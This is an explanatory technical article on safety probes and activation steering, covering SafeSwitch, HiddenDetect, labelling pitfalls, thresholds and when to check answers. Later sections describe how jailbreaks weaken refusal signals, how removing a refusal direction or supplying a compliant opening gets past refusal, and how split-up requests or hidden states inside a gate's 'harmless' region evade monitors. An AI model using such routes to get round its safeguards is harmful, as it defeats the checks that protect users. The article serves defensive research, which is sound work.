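# Activation steering with safety probes: detecting harmful outputs in progress and redirecting them

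## What probes and steering do inside a language model

A safety probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing text to estimate whether a request, or the answer in progress, is harmful. Activation steering changes those numbers during the computation so that the model writes something different. When the two are combined as a safeguard, the probe produces a risk score, and a rule called the gate triggers an intervention if the score is above a threshold. The intervention changes the rest of the answer. Both parts need access to a model's internals, so nearly all published research uses openly released models, most of them small by current standards.

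### From a prompt to the next token

"How do I kill the lights in my room?" is a harmless request with an alarming verb, adapted from an example in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Chat software first wraps the question in a template, which adds a few marker tokens after it to show that the user has finished and the assistant's turn begins. A tokeniser cuts the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the open models used in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

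Every layer makes two additions to the vector h of each token:

h ← h + Attention(h and the vectors of earlier tokens)

h ← h + MLP(h)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small neural network within the layer, transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Through attention, hidden states near the end of the prompt can carry information about everything before them.

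The output layer takes the final token's hidden state after the last layer and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For the question about the lights, the most likely token might be "You" or "To". For a request to build a weapon, a safety-trained model gives most of the probability to "I", the start of "I cannot help with that".

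The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, which produces hidden states for the entire request before the user sees any output. It then generates the answer in a loop called decoding. It picks a token, appends it to the text, runs that token through all the layers to get a new set of hidden states, and picks the next.

### Reading a hidden state

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

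p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here w is the list of weights, b is the constant and σ is the sigmoid function. To train the probe, developers run the model on prompts with known labels, record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and adjust w and b until p is near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for harmless ones. The model's own weights do not change.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the technique for image-recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers, which take a reading without disturbing what they measure. In one such network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. The later layers rearrange the information in the input, without adding to it, into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. This is also why the choice of layer matters so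 much for a safety probe.

Some systems use a small neural network as the probe. It computes several weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to each, such as setting negative values to zero, and combines the results in a final sigmoid. It can draw a curved boundary, which helps when harmful states lie on both sides of harmless ones, but it has more parameters to fit. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters and a network with 64 intermediate units has about 262,000, though both are tiny compared with a model that has eight billion.

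Good separation of the training prompts proves little when there are few prompts and many dimensions. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) fitted linear boundaries to ten prompts per class in a 3,584-dimensional space, and they note that any linear classifier can separate so few points perfectly.

### Changing a hidden state

A steering vector is a direction that engineers add to hidden states to make some behaviour more likely. The usual recipe is difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the hidden states of each set at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

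v = mean(h over harmful prompts) − mean(h over harmless prompts)

During a later run, the update is

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. With α = 1 the update carries the average harmless state exactly onto the average harmful one. A negative α pushes the other way.

Stronger steering lowers the quality of the text. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim. On arithmetic questions, a judge model rated the coherence of the answers at 9.2 out of 10 with α = 0.5, 4.2 with α = 1 and 1.0 with α = 2. They added vectors at five neighbouring layers, so these α values do not carry over to a method that steers one layer, but similar declines are common.

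In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how an added vector changes the words produced by three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They added a refusal vector to the prompt's tokens during prefill and to each token during decoding. About a tenth of the connections between a model's components were enough to recover 85% of the effect. When they froze the attention pattern, meaning which earlier tokens each token draws on, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance. So the vector seems to work mostly by changing the content that attention passes along, and much less by changing which tokens that content comes from.

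### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts give the states (4, 2) and (2, 2), with mean (3, 2). Two harmless prompts give (1, 0) and (1, 2), with mean (1, 1). The steering vector is v = (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1). Let the trained probe have weights w = (1, 1) and constant b = −3.5, so that its output is above 0.5 for both harmful prompts and below 0.5 for both harmless ones.

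A new request produces the state h = (2.5, 1.5). The weighted sum is 2.5 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) = 0.62. If the threshold is 0.6, the gate fires and the system adds v.

| Change to the state | New state | w · h + b | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Add v | (4.5, 2.5) | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Subtract v | (0.5, 0.5) | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| Add (1, −1) | (3.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

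Adding v raises the risk score but also makes the model more likely to refuse a doubtful request. This is because v pushes the request's state towards the average state for harmful prompts, most of which a safety-trained model refuses. Subtracting v lowers the score to 0.08, but the request is just as dangerous as before and the model is more likely to answer it. A low score after steering is therefore not evidence that the answer is safe, which can only be judged from the text. The last row shows a change that might alter the answer but does not change this probe's score, because it is at a right angle to the probe's weights.

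### How the two techniques came together

Researchers had combined reading activations with steering them before anyone applied the two to refusal. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe a 2020 system that used a separate classifier to shift a model's activations towards a chosen attribute, and a 2023 method, inference-time intervention, that used trained probes to decide where to steer for truthfulness. Their own method, activation addition, was simpler and needed no training. They subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love", scaled the difference and added it to the activations in a later run. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023)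 used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one, which reduces noise in the vector, and added the resulting vector at every position after the prompt.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a single direction that controlled refusal in each of the 13 open chat models they tested, the largest with 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. From these candidate directions, they kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga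 could be dangerous.

The yoga answer shows how powerful the refusal direction is and why it is useless as a safeguard if it is always on. It has to be applied selectively, and a reading of the hidden states can determine when. Lee and colleagues made steering conditional on such a reading, and later systems use a trained safety probe to decide when to intervene.

Later work has qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searched for refusal directions using gradient descent instead of averaging. It found several that work independently, as well as cones in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including safety refusals,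 missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

These directions had almost the same effect in use, though. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B along each of the 11 at a strong setting, it refused 92 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of the benign ones. Rates this close to 100% cannot distinguish the directions well, but the two rates also rose together at weaker settings. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. Khindkar and Povarova measured this in the same model by adding a harmfulness direction while it responded to ten questions about itself, such as requests for its system prompt. The model kept refusing, but words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of equal size left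 them at 1.13 to 2.16. The sample is tiny and the models come from one family.

For someone building a safeguard, then, a single direction is still useful for inducing refusal, even though it doesn't explain well how refusal works. Zhao and colleagues raise a more awkward problem for probes, which is that a probe that detects refusal may reveal little about harm. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template. The states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the first position and by whether the model was going to refuse at the second. They then appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering harmless prompts along the harmfulness direction tended to change the reply from "No" to an affirmative one, while steering along the refusal direction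 left it at "No".

### Compared with text classifiers and safety training

The most common alternative is a separate classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, a language model that classifies the text of a prompt or an answer. It works with any model, even one whose internals are inaccessible, and its operator can replace it without changing the rest of the system. But it has to process the text again, while a probe reuses computation that the model already performs, though a probe must be fitted separately for each model. Bajwa and Poesio cite earlier work on detecting high-stakes conversations in which a probe rivalled fine-tuned monitor models with up to a million times less computation. Zhao and colleagues report that a detector built from the model's own hidden states matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B at detecting harmful requests across several kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get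 around a model's refusals). A text classifier can only block an answer or send it back, whereas steering can change the answer while the model writes it.

Safety training changes a model's weights, so its effects apply to every prompt, and undoing them requires changing the weights again. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so an operator can apply it only to selected requests, adjust its strength or switch it off. It does not replace training. Arditi and colleagues extracted their directions from chat models that developers had already trained to refuse, so adding the vector triggers a behaviour the models had learned in training.

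### Three choices in every system

With a probe, a gate and a steering vector, the whole mechanism fits on one line, where θ is the threshold:

h′ = h + αv if p > θ; otherwise h′ = h

Some systems use another intervention instead of the addition, but their designers still have to decide what p predicts, when to compute it and what to do when it exceeds θ.

A probe can target a harmful request, a coming refusal or harmful content in the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. A probe for harmfulness could therefore still flag such a prompt when a probe for refusal would miss it. A probe for harmful content in the answer addresses a different problem, since a model may answer an alarming question safely.

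A probe can take readings at any point from the end of prefill to the last token of decoding. A reading at the end of prefill comes before the user sees anything and takes almost no compute, but it can only be used to predict the answer. Readings during decoding cover what the model is writing, though the user may already have seen part of it. Small differences in position also matter. When Zhao and colleagues removed the template tokens after the instruction, Llama 3 8B refused 58.9% of harmful prompts instead of 96%, which suggests that much of the refusal signal forms in those few tokens.

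When the gate fires, a suppressive intervention stops the answer. It can add the refusal direction, halt generation, or switch on a refusal head, a trained change to the output layer that makes refusal words more likely. Redirection instead steers the model towards a safe response other than refusal, such as an explanation of the risk, a harmless alternative or a referral to an expert. If the probe wrongly flags a question about the lights in someone's room, a redirected answer may still be useful to them, while a refusal would not be. But because the model keeps writing, redirection also leaves more room for harmful content to return.

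## Choosing what the probe predicts, and training it

Before collecting any training data, developers have to decide what a probe's score should mean. Most safety probes aim at one of four targets:

- The request is harmful. This label depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every model.
- The model will comply. This label depends on what one particular model does with the prompt, so developers have to redo it for each model.
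- The response will be harmful. This label depends on the text the model writes, whatever the user asked for.
- The model is inclined to refuse. This describes the hidden states themselves, for instance how far they lie along a refusal direction, and it can differ from what the model ends up writing.

*SafeSwitch* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks how rule-breakers usually advertise or distribute explicit content. Llama 3.1 8B refused in one sentence. Yi-1.5-9B, another open model, outlined the tactics, including attempts to avoid detection. The table adds two replies that a model could plausibly have given instead.

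| Reply | Harmful request | Compliance | Harmful response | Inclined to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence refusal (Llama) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tactics and ways to avoid detection (Yi) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Warning signs for content moderators | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| An apology, then the tactics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first |

A gate on harmful requests would fire in every row, even though Llama was already refusing and a moderator could have used the list of warning signs. A gate on compliance alone would fire on nearly all harmless requests, because models comply with those too. A detector that treats a strong refusal signal as a warning would flag Llama's refusal, which needed no steering, and could miss Yi's answer. A safeguard is meant to prevent harmful responses, but they are the hardest target to predict before the model has written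 anything.

Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal harmfulness signal, so a harmful-request probe may keep working after someone trains the model not to refuse. The harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did, so a harmful-request probe needs training examples from every category its operator cares about.

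### SafeSwitch: two probes multiplied

Han and colleagues split the harmful-response target in two. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on harmless requests, harmful requests that it refused and harmful requests that it answered, then projected the hidden states onto the two directions in which they varied most. The groups overlapped in the early layers. In deeper layers, one straight line separated most harmless requests from harmful ones, and another, nearly at a right angle to it, separated refusals from compliance. Han and colleagues concluded that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are largely independent processes, and they trained a probe for each:

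p(unsafe response) = p(harmful instruction) × p(compliance)

The gate fires when the product is above 0.5. The probabilities below are invented to show how it behaves.

| Request | p(harmful instruction) | p(compliance) | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, model will refuse | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 | Does not fire |
| Harmful, model will answer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 | Fires |
| Ordinary question | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.030 | Does not fire |
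| Doubtful on both counts | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.490 | Does not fire |

SafeSwitch does not intervene on the plainly harmful request, which scores 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, because the model is going to refuse it anyway. Multiplying the scores works less well for the doubtful request. Each probe gives its own event a 70% probability, but the product, 0.49, falls just below the threshold. When the two scores are equal, both must exceed 0.71 for SafeSwitch to intervene.

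Multiplying the probabilities of harm and compliance gives the true probability of both only if the two are independent among requests with the same hidden states. The near right angle is weak evidence of independence, since it comes from a two-dimensional picture of a 4,096-dimensional space. A better argument for multiplying is that, at the end of prefill, the product beat a single probe trained directly on harmful responses by at least 4 points of F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful responses that the probe flags).

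Han and colleagues describe the timing inconsistently. They write that the probe monitors hidden states continuously during decoding, but their formula takes only the prompt as input. In the experiments, the harmful-instruction probe read the prompt's last token during prefill, and the compliance probe read the hidden state after the model had generated three tokens. The gate made its decision at that point, and the reported set-up includes no later readings. The two probes read at different points because generated tokens made compliance easier to predict but made the harmful-instruction probe worse, since the harm in a request depends only on the prompt.

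Probes were more accurate at deeper layers. Before decoding, F1 passed 85% only in the last few layers of Llama 3.1 8B. With three generated tokens, it passed 90% for Llama and 87% for Qwen2.5 7B, Yi-1.5-9B and Ministral 8B. Reading more of the answer helped little, and the curves that Han and colleagues fitted level off between 87% and 91%. The size of the network mattered even less. For the direct target, a linear probe scored 84.2%, the small network with 64 intermediate units that they adopted scored 85.4%, and the best of the seven designs they tried scored 86.2%.

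When the gate fires, SafeSwitch replaces the model's output matrix T with a refusal head T_R:

P(next token) = softmax(T_R h) if p > 0.5; otherwise softmax(T h)

Here h is the hidden state after the last layer. Han and colleagues trained only T_R, which holds about 6% of the model's parameters, on refusals that GPT-4o had written, each with a reason. The swap happens after the last layer, so the hidden states from prefill stay valid and the model does not have to process the prompt again. *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper with the same main results, describes adding T_R to T instead. The two descriptions agree if T_R in the earlier version is the change that fine-tuning makes.

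They tested the system on five benchmarks. SORRY-Bench contains unsafe requests in 45 categories, some of them reworded with jailbreak techniques, and TrustLLM supplies further harmful prompts. XSTest measures over-refusal using harmless questions that sound dangerous. AlpacaEval has a judge model compare answers with GPT-4's, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

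| System | Complies on SORRY-Bench (lower is better) | Complies on TrustLLM (lower is better) | XSTest | AlpacaEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 19.2 | 73.5 | 32.6 | 68.1 |
| Prompt urging caution | 49.4 | 10.4 | 63.5 | 29.9 | 67.7 |
| Refusal head always on | 2.3 | 4.5 | 36.5 | 17.2 | 66.9 |
| SafeSwitch | 6.6 | 7.6 | 62.5 | 30.6 | 68.1 |

The gate recovers nearly all of the usefulness on general tasks that a model loses with a permanent refusal head. The remaining loss is mostly on harmless questions that contain alarming words. XSTest scores dropped by 9 points for Qwen, 11 for Llama, 20 for Yi and 23.5 for Ministral. Han and colleagues report that harmful outputs fell by about 80% overall, with reductions of 85 to 91% on SORRY-Bench and 61 to 74% on TrustLLM, depending on the model. Circuit Breaker, an alternative method that retrains a model to alter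 its hidden states on unsafe outputs, left Llama complying with 25% of SORRY-Bench requests, with a slightly better AlpacaEval score of 31.1%.

SafeSwitch also raised the share of Llama's refusals that came with an explanation from 33% to 70%, but the refusals it added could account for the whole increase. The calculation below assumes that the shares describe SORRY-Bench, where Llama originally refused 41.9% of requests and SafeSwitch added refusals for another 51.6%. If every new refusal had an explanation and the old ones stayed as they were, the share would be (0.334 × 41.9 + 51.6) / 93.5 = 70%, matching the reported figure. The same calculation for Yi gives 79%, against a reported 80%. A user whose request the model would have refused anyway probably still gets a refusal without an explanation.

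The main safety figures were measured on benchmarks that also supplied training data. SORRY-Bench supplied it for the probes, and both safety benchmarks supplied it for the refusal head. Llama still did well on other benchmarks, where its score for unsafe behaviour fell from 12.0 to 1.3 on HEx-PHI and from 6.0 to 1.0 on HarmBench, though these scores were already low. The earlier version of the paper reports weaker results for other models. With a refusal head trained only on SORRY-Bench, compliance on TrustLLM fell from 28.1% to 26.1% for Qwen and from 36.8% to 34.3% for Yi, which Han and colleagues nevertheless describe as good generalisation. Qwen still complied with 25.7% of TrustLLM prompts when the head was trained on TrustLLM refusals, so unfamiliar requests cannot fully explain the weak results.

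### HiddenDetect: refusal words instead of a trained probe

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's tendency to refuse without training a probe. It studies models that accept images as well as text, where an attacker can hide part of a harmful request in a picture. The method applies the model's output matrix, normally used only after the last layer, to hidden states from earlier layers as well. This shows roughly which words each state already makes likely.

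To build the detector, Jiang and colleagues listed words that often appeared when the model refused harmful prompts. They then looked at the five highest-scoring tokens at each layer, added any other words related to refusal, and repeated this until they found almost no new ones. The final list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "unfortunately", "illegal" and "harmful". They turned the list into a vector r, with a 1 for each listed token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary.

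For a new prompt, the method takes the hidden state of the last token at each layer l, converts it into vocabulary scores z_l, and computes the cosine similarity with r:

F_l = (z_l · r) / (‖z_l‖ ‖r‖)

Jiang and colleagues used six harmful and six harmless examples to choose which layers to include in the risk score. At each layer, they averaged F_l over each group and calculated the gap between the two averages. They kept all layers from the first to the last where this gap was wider than at the final layer, which in LLaVA-1.6-7B meant layers 16 to 29. The risk score is the area under F_l across these layers, calculated with the trapezoidal rule, and a prompt counts as unsafe if its score exceeds a threshold.

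A diagram in the paper illustrates this with similarities of −0.001, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.014 for a harmful prompt and −0.002, 0.005, 0.006, 0.007 and 0.006 for a harmless one. If these came from five neighbouring layers, the areas would be 0.0515 and 0.0200, so any threshold between them would separate the prompts. The similarities are small because r has only 20 non-zero entries in a vocabulary of many thousands.

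Jiang and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over four test sets, HiddenDetect averaged 0.922 on LLaVA, 0.903 on CogVLM and 0.826 on Qwen-VL. GradSafe, a detector that examines the model's gradients, averaged 0.798, 0.776 and 0.721 on the same models. Much of HiddenDetect's performance depended on which layers it used. On harmful requests written into images, its AUROC was 0.830 with the selected layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 with only the unselected layers.

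Jailbreaks often weaken the refusal signal, which could cause a refusal detector to miss them. Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts gave weaker signals than direct versions of the same requests, and that the signals peaked in later layers. In the final layer, many harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones. Adding up the signal over the middle layers seems to capture some of the signal that is lost by the final layer.

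The image-attack tests overstate how well HiddenDetect separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, because their harmless examples came from MM-Vet, a general test of visual skills whose questions look nothing like attacks. On XSTest, where harmless and harmful questions share vocabulary, LLaVA's AUROC was 0.868, compared with 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench, one of the image sets. The word list may contribute to the lower AUROC, since it includes topic words such as "criminal", "deadly" and "conspiracy", and a history question could raise HiddenDetect's score without making the model more likely to refuse. HiddenDetect also only flags prompts, so an operator has to supply the intervention. It has no weights to train, but people still have to choose the words, label twelve examples and set a threshold.

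### Labels and matched pairs

A trained probe needs many more labels. SafeSwitch labelled requests by their source. It counted original SORRY-Bench prompts as unsafe, and counted harmless rewrites of them and questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, as safe. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B classified whether each response complied. SafeSwitch labelled a response harmful when the request was unsafe and the model had complied.

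That rule is easy to apply, but it marks the list of warning signs for moderators as harmful and can never mark a harmful answer to an innocent request. When the probe classifies such responses correctly, the results table counts them as probe errors, and only someone who rereads them will notice that the labels are wrong. One of the misses SafeSwitch lists is a request for a sign praising Shinto, which SORRY-Bench counts as unsafe because it promotes a religion. Many operators would be happy for a probe not to flag that request.

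Labels can also describe text that the probe doesn't read. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained six-layer networks of the same design on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for three datasets. F1 was 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0 and 82.7% on BeaverTails. BeaverTails labels question-answer pairs by whether the answer is harmful, but the probe read only prompts. If a question occurs once with a safe answer and once with a harmful one, the probe receives identical inputs with opposite labels, and no network can fit both. Typically, the score then stalls whatever the probe's size, while classifiers that read the answers do better. BeaverDam, a 7-billion-parameter moderation model, reached 89.9% on BeaverTails. The mismatch can't account for everything, though, because the probe scored about the same on AEGIS 2.0, where Khatri and colleagues describe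 the task as classifying prompts.

Many researchers label responses as compliance or refusal by searching for stock phrases, as Zhao and colleagues did with a list that includes "Sorry, I cannot". A response that apologizes and then gives the forbidden tactics is therefore labeled a refusal. A probe trained on such labels will look accurate when tested against the phrase list, but much less accurate when tested against the judgments of a person or model that reads the full responses.

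Matched pairs are meant to stop a probe from learning features that merely accompany harm. If the harmful prompts are short commands and the harmless ones are long questions, a probe can score well by detecting length. Han and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o to explain what was wrong with each unsafe prompt and then rewrite it, keeping the sentence structure and replacing the harmful content words. A request for household cleaners that could poison a neighbour's dog became a request for homemade desserts to serve at a friend's party. With the SQuAD questions, this gave them 11,000 instructions, and they used 80% for training and 20% for evaluation.

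These pairs control for structure but not for topic. Poison appears on one side and desserts on the other, so a probe that reacts to words about violence will separate them perfectly. Han and colleagues did not require the two sides to be close in content, because even GPT-4o had trouble drawing finer distinctions. As a result, the probe wrongly flagged an average of 2.6% of cases on SORRY-Bench, 9.7% on AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions and 21.4% on XSTest across the four models. False alarms included "How do I kill a mosquito in my room?", a question about attacking an enemy base in a video game, and one about discrimination under the Jim Crow laws.

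A closer pair would keep the alarming word and change the intent, such as killing a mosquito and killing a neighbour's dog. The probe also needs examples of harm without alarming words. The SafeSwitch probes did worst on environmental crimes, financial advice and religious promotion. An average over all 45 categories would hide this, so developers should report accuracy for each category as well as the total.

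### Layer, token position and pooling

SafeSwitch's probes did best near the end of the network, while HiddenDetect did best in the middle and upper layers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a trained probe learns its own weights at each layer, whereas HiddenDetect applies a fixed matrix to every layer and looks for particular words. The models and inputs also differ. It is safer to train a probe at several layers and choose among them on validation data. Khatri and colleagues used only the last layer, so their results don't show whether an earlier one would have done better.

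Choosing the layer on the test data is a common mistake, and the score then drops on new data. If the layer is chosen from very few examples, swapping a handful of prompts can change the choice, which is a risk with HiddenDetect's twelve examples. The best layer for detection is not necessarily the best one for steering.

A probe has to read a token position that suits what it predicts. In the models that Zhao and colleagues studied, the chat template's last token mainly reflected refusal, so a harmful-request probe that reads it may learn to detect refusal instead. Overall accuracy will not reveal this, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. A probe with this problem misses the harmful requests the model accepts and flags the harmless ones it refuses. SafeSwitch's harmful-instruction probe read the last input token, so it may have the same problem if its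 prompts used the usual chat template.

Most of the systems described so far use last-token pooling, meaning that they read the hidden state of a single token. Two common alternatives combine all T tokens:

mean pooling: score = σ(w · h̄ + b), where h̄ = (h₁ + … + h_T) / T

max pooling: score = the largest σ(w · h_t + b) over all tokens t

Mean pooling dilutes brief harm. If ten tokens in a 200-token prompt have harmful-looking states, they make up only 5% of the average, so recall falls as prompts get longer. Max pooling instead causes more false alarms on long prompts, because every token is another chance to cross the threshold. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of crossing it by accident, a harmless 1,000-token prompt would trigger the gate with probability 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%. Neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still rise with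 length. Splitting the results by prompt length exposes both problems. Google's engineers had to deal with long inputs when they built probes for Gemini.

Han and colleagues suspect that SafeSwitch loses information by reading only the final token. One of the harmful prompts it missed asked for an explanation of quantum computers, a reversed linked list (a standard programming exercise) and a hurtful remark about someone's parenting. The request for the hurtful remark came last, so its distance from the final token cannot explain the miss.

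### Threshold and held-out data

SafeSwitch uses a threshold of 0.5, above which the combined score implies that an unsafe response is more likely than not. This is a sensible default if the scores are well calibrated and both kinds of error are equally harmful, but neither is true in most deployments. The earlier version of the paper notes that users can move the threshold to make a model more or less cautious. A better way to set it is to run the probe on a large sample of harmless requests like those the system will receive, decide what share of false alarms is tolerable, and pick the lowest threshold that stays within that limit. Recall at that threshold is then the important measure of the probe's performance. HiddenDetect reports AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, so its results do not show how it would perform at any one of them.

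A badly set threshold is easy to overlook on a balanced test set. SafeSwitch's probe wrongly flagged 9.7% of harmless requests on AlpacaEval and missed 7.0% of harmful responses on SORRY-Bench. At those rates, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, about 91% of its flags would be correct. But if only one request in a thousand led to a harmful response, about 1% of its flags would be correct. Out of 100,000 requests, it would catch 93 of the 100 harmful cases and flag about 9,700 harmless ones. How the gate handles those harmless requests would then matter more than the probe's F1 score.

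A probe should be tested on data from other sources as well as on a random split of its own dataset. SORRY-Bench contains differently worded versions of its requests, so a random split can put one version in the training set and another in the test set. Memorizing the request can then raise the probe's test score. Keeping all versions of a request in the same set prevents this, but the training and test sets still share writers, topics and labelling rules. SafeSwitch's probes were trained on data from SORRY-Bench, and its false-positive rate rose from 2.6% on that benchmark to 12.2% on TrustLLM, which wasn't used for training.

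Khatri and colleagues' 99.1% on WildJailbreak needs the same caution. They present adversarial prompts as the main threat, but they trained and tested only on the dataset's non-adversarial prompts, about 100,000 of its 261,000. Across the three datasets they used, they tested each probe only on examples from the dataset it was trained on. The same network scored 99% on one dataset and 83% on the two others, so the figures probably reflect the difficulty of each dataset more than the quality of the probe. Training on two of the datasets and testing on the third would better show how the probe handles requests that its developers did not collect.

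## When to read the probe: before the answer, at its start or throughout

A system can read its probe at the end of prefill, over the first few generated tokens, or repeatedly during decoding. A later reading draws on more evidence, but the gate can then prevent less of a harmful output because the model has already generated more of it.

| Moment | What the probe can use | What it misses | Text the user may already have |
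|---|---|---|---|
| End of prefill | The request | Anything that depends on how the answer turns out | None |
| First few tokens | The request and the opening words, which often show whether the model is refusing | Harm that starts later | A few words, or none if the service holds them back |
| Repeated checks during decoding | The request and everything written so far | Harm that falls between checks or is too brief to raise the score | Everything released before the alarm |

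An intervention at the end of prefill can still shape the whole answer. But models usually pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and a list of tactics on the next. The hidden states at the end of prefill are identical in both runs. If a prompt produces a harmful answer three times in ten, the best score a probe can give it is 0.3, and the gate will be wrong on some of those runs wherever the threshold is set.

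Some requests also look harmless until the model starts to answer them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attacks on Anthropic's safeguards that split a harmful request into fragments and scattered them through innocent material. Classifiers that read only the prompt could miss the request, but it often became recognisable once the model began to put the fragments together. Anthropic's replacement, an exchange classifier, judges the prompt first and then re-examines the conversation in batches of tokens as the model writes. It is a fine-tuned language model rather than a probe, but the same question of when to check applies to probes.

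Paid attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system over 695,000 queries (0.019 per thousand) and 2 in the new one over 226,000 (0.009 per thousand). With only two cases, the new system's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.03 per thousand, a range that includes the older system's rate. Both systems monitored the output as it streamed, so the comparison tests whether reading an answer together with its prompt helps, but doesn't measure how much a prompt-only check would have missed.

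How much text reaches the user before an alarm depends on how the service releases it. A service can stream each token immediately, hold back a short buffer, or wait for the complete answer. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks every token before release. The user may still see some harmful text, because the score may need several harmful tokens before it crosses the threshold. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses) of at least 0.95 for a monitor that had seen 18% of a response's tokens on average. In a 500-token answer, that is a delay of 90 tokens, or about a paragraph.

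### Reading the first tokens of the answer

Safety-trained models usually refuse in their first few words, so the start of the answer is a good place to read the probe. Reading past the third token improved SafeSwitch's compliance probe only slightly.

The opening of an answer matters more when the model did not write it. Some interfaces let the caller supply the first words, and the model continues from there. This has ordinary uses, such as setting the format of a reply, but an opening that agrees to a harmful request can take the model past the point where it would have refused.

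A probe that reads the last token of the request cannot detect an opening that someone else has written for the answer. Attention only draws on earlier tokens, so the hidden states of the request are the same whatever follows them. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that models complied even though the reading at this position still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. A gate that detects harmful requests would therefore still fire, but one that predicts compliance would not, because its reading reflects the refusal the model would have written without that opening.

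A probe could instead read the last token of the whole input, including the supplied opening. According to Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, the hidden state there resembles that of a model answering a harmless question, so the gate may stay closed for a different reason. Mitra turns this into a general argument. Suppose a gate treats some region B of the space of hidden states as harmless, and intervenes only when the state at one chosen layer lies outside B:

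intervene if h ∉ B; otherwise leave the answer alone

The gate does not intervene against any attack that places h inside B, however harmful the answer is. This is true whether B is a cone, a subspace or some other region, and whether the gate checks once or at every token. Mitra applies the argument to several methods, including Lee and colleagues' conditional steering.

The argument is sound, but it follows almost directly from the definition of the gate. It doesn't establish how hard it is to find inputs that land in B, or how often a supplied opening lands there. A probe on the response has the same weakness in principle, since there are also states in which it does not fire. Moving the probe to the response helps only if attackers find those states harder to reach.

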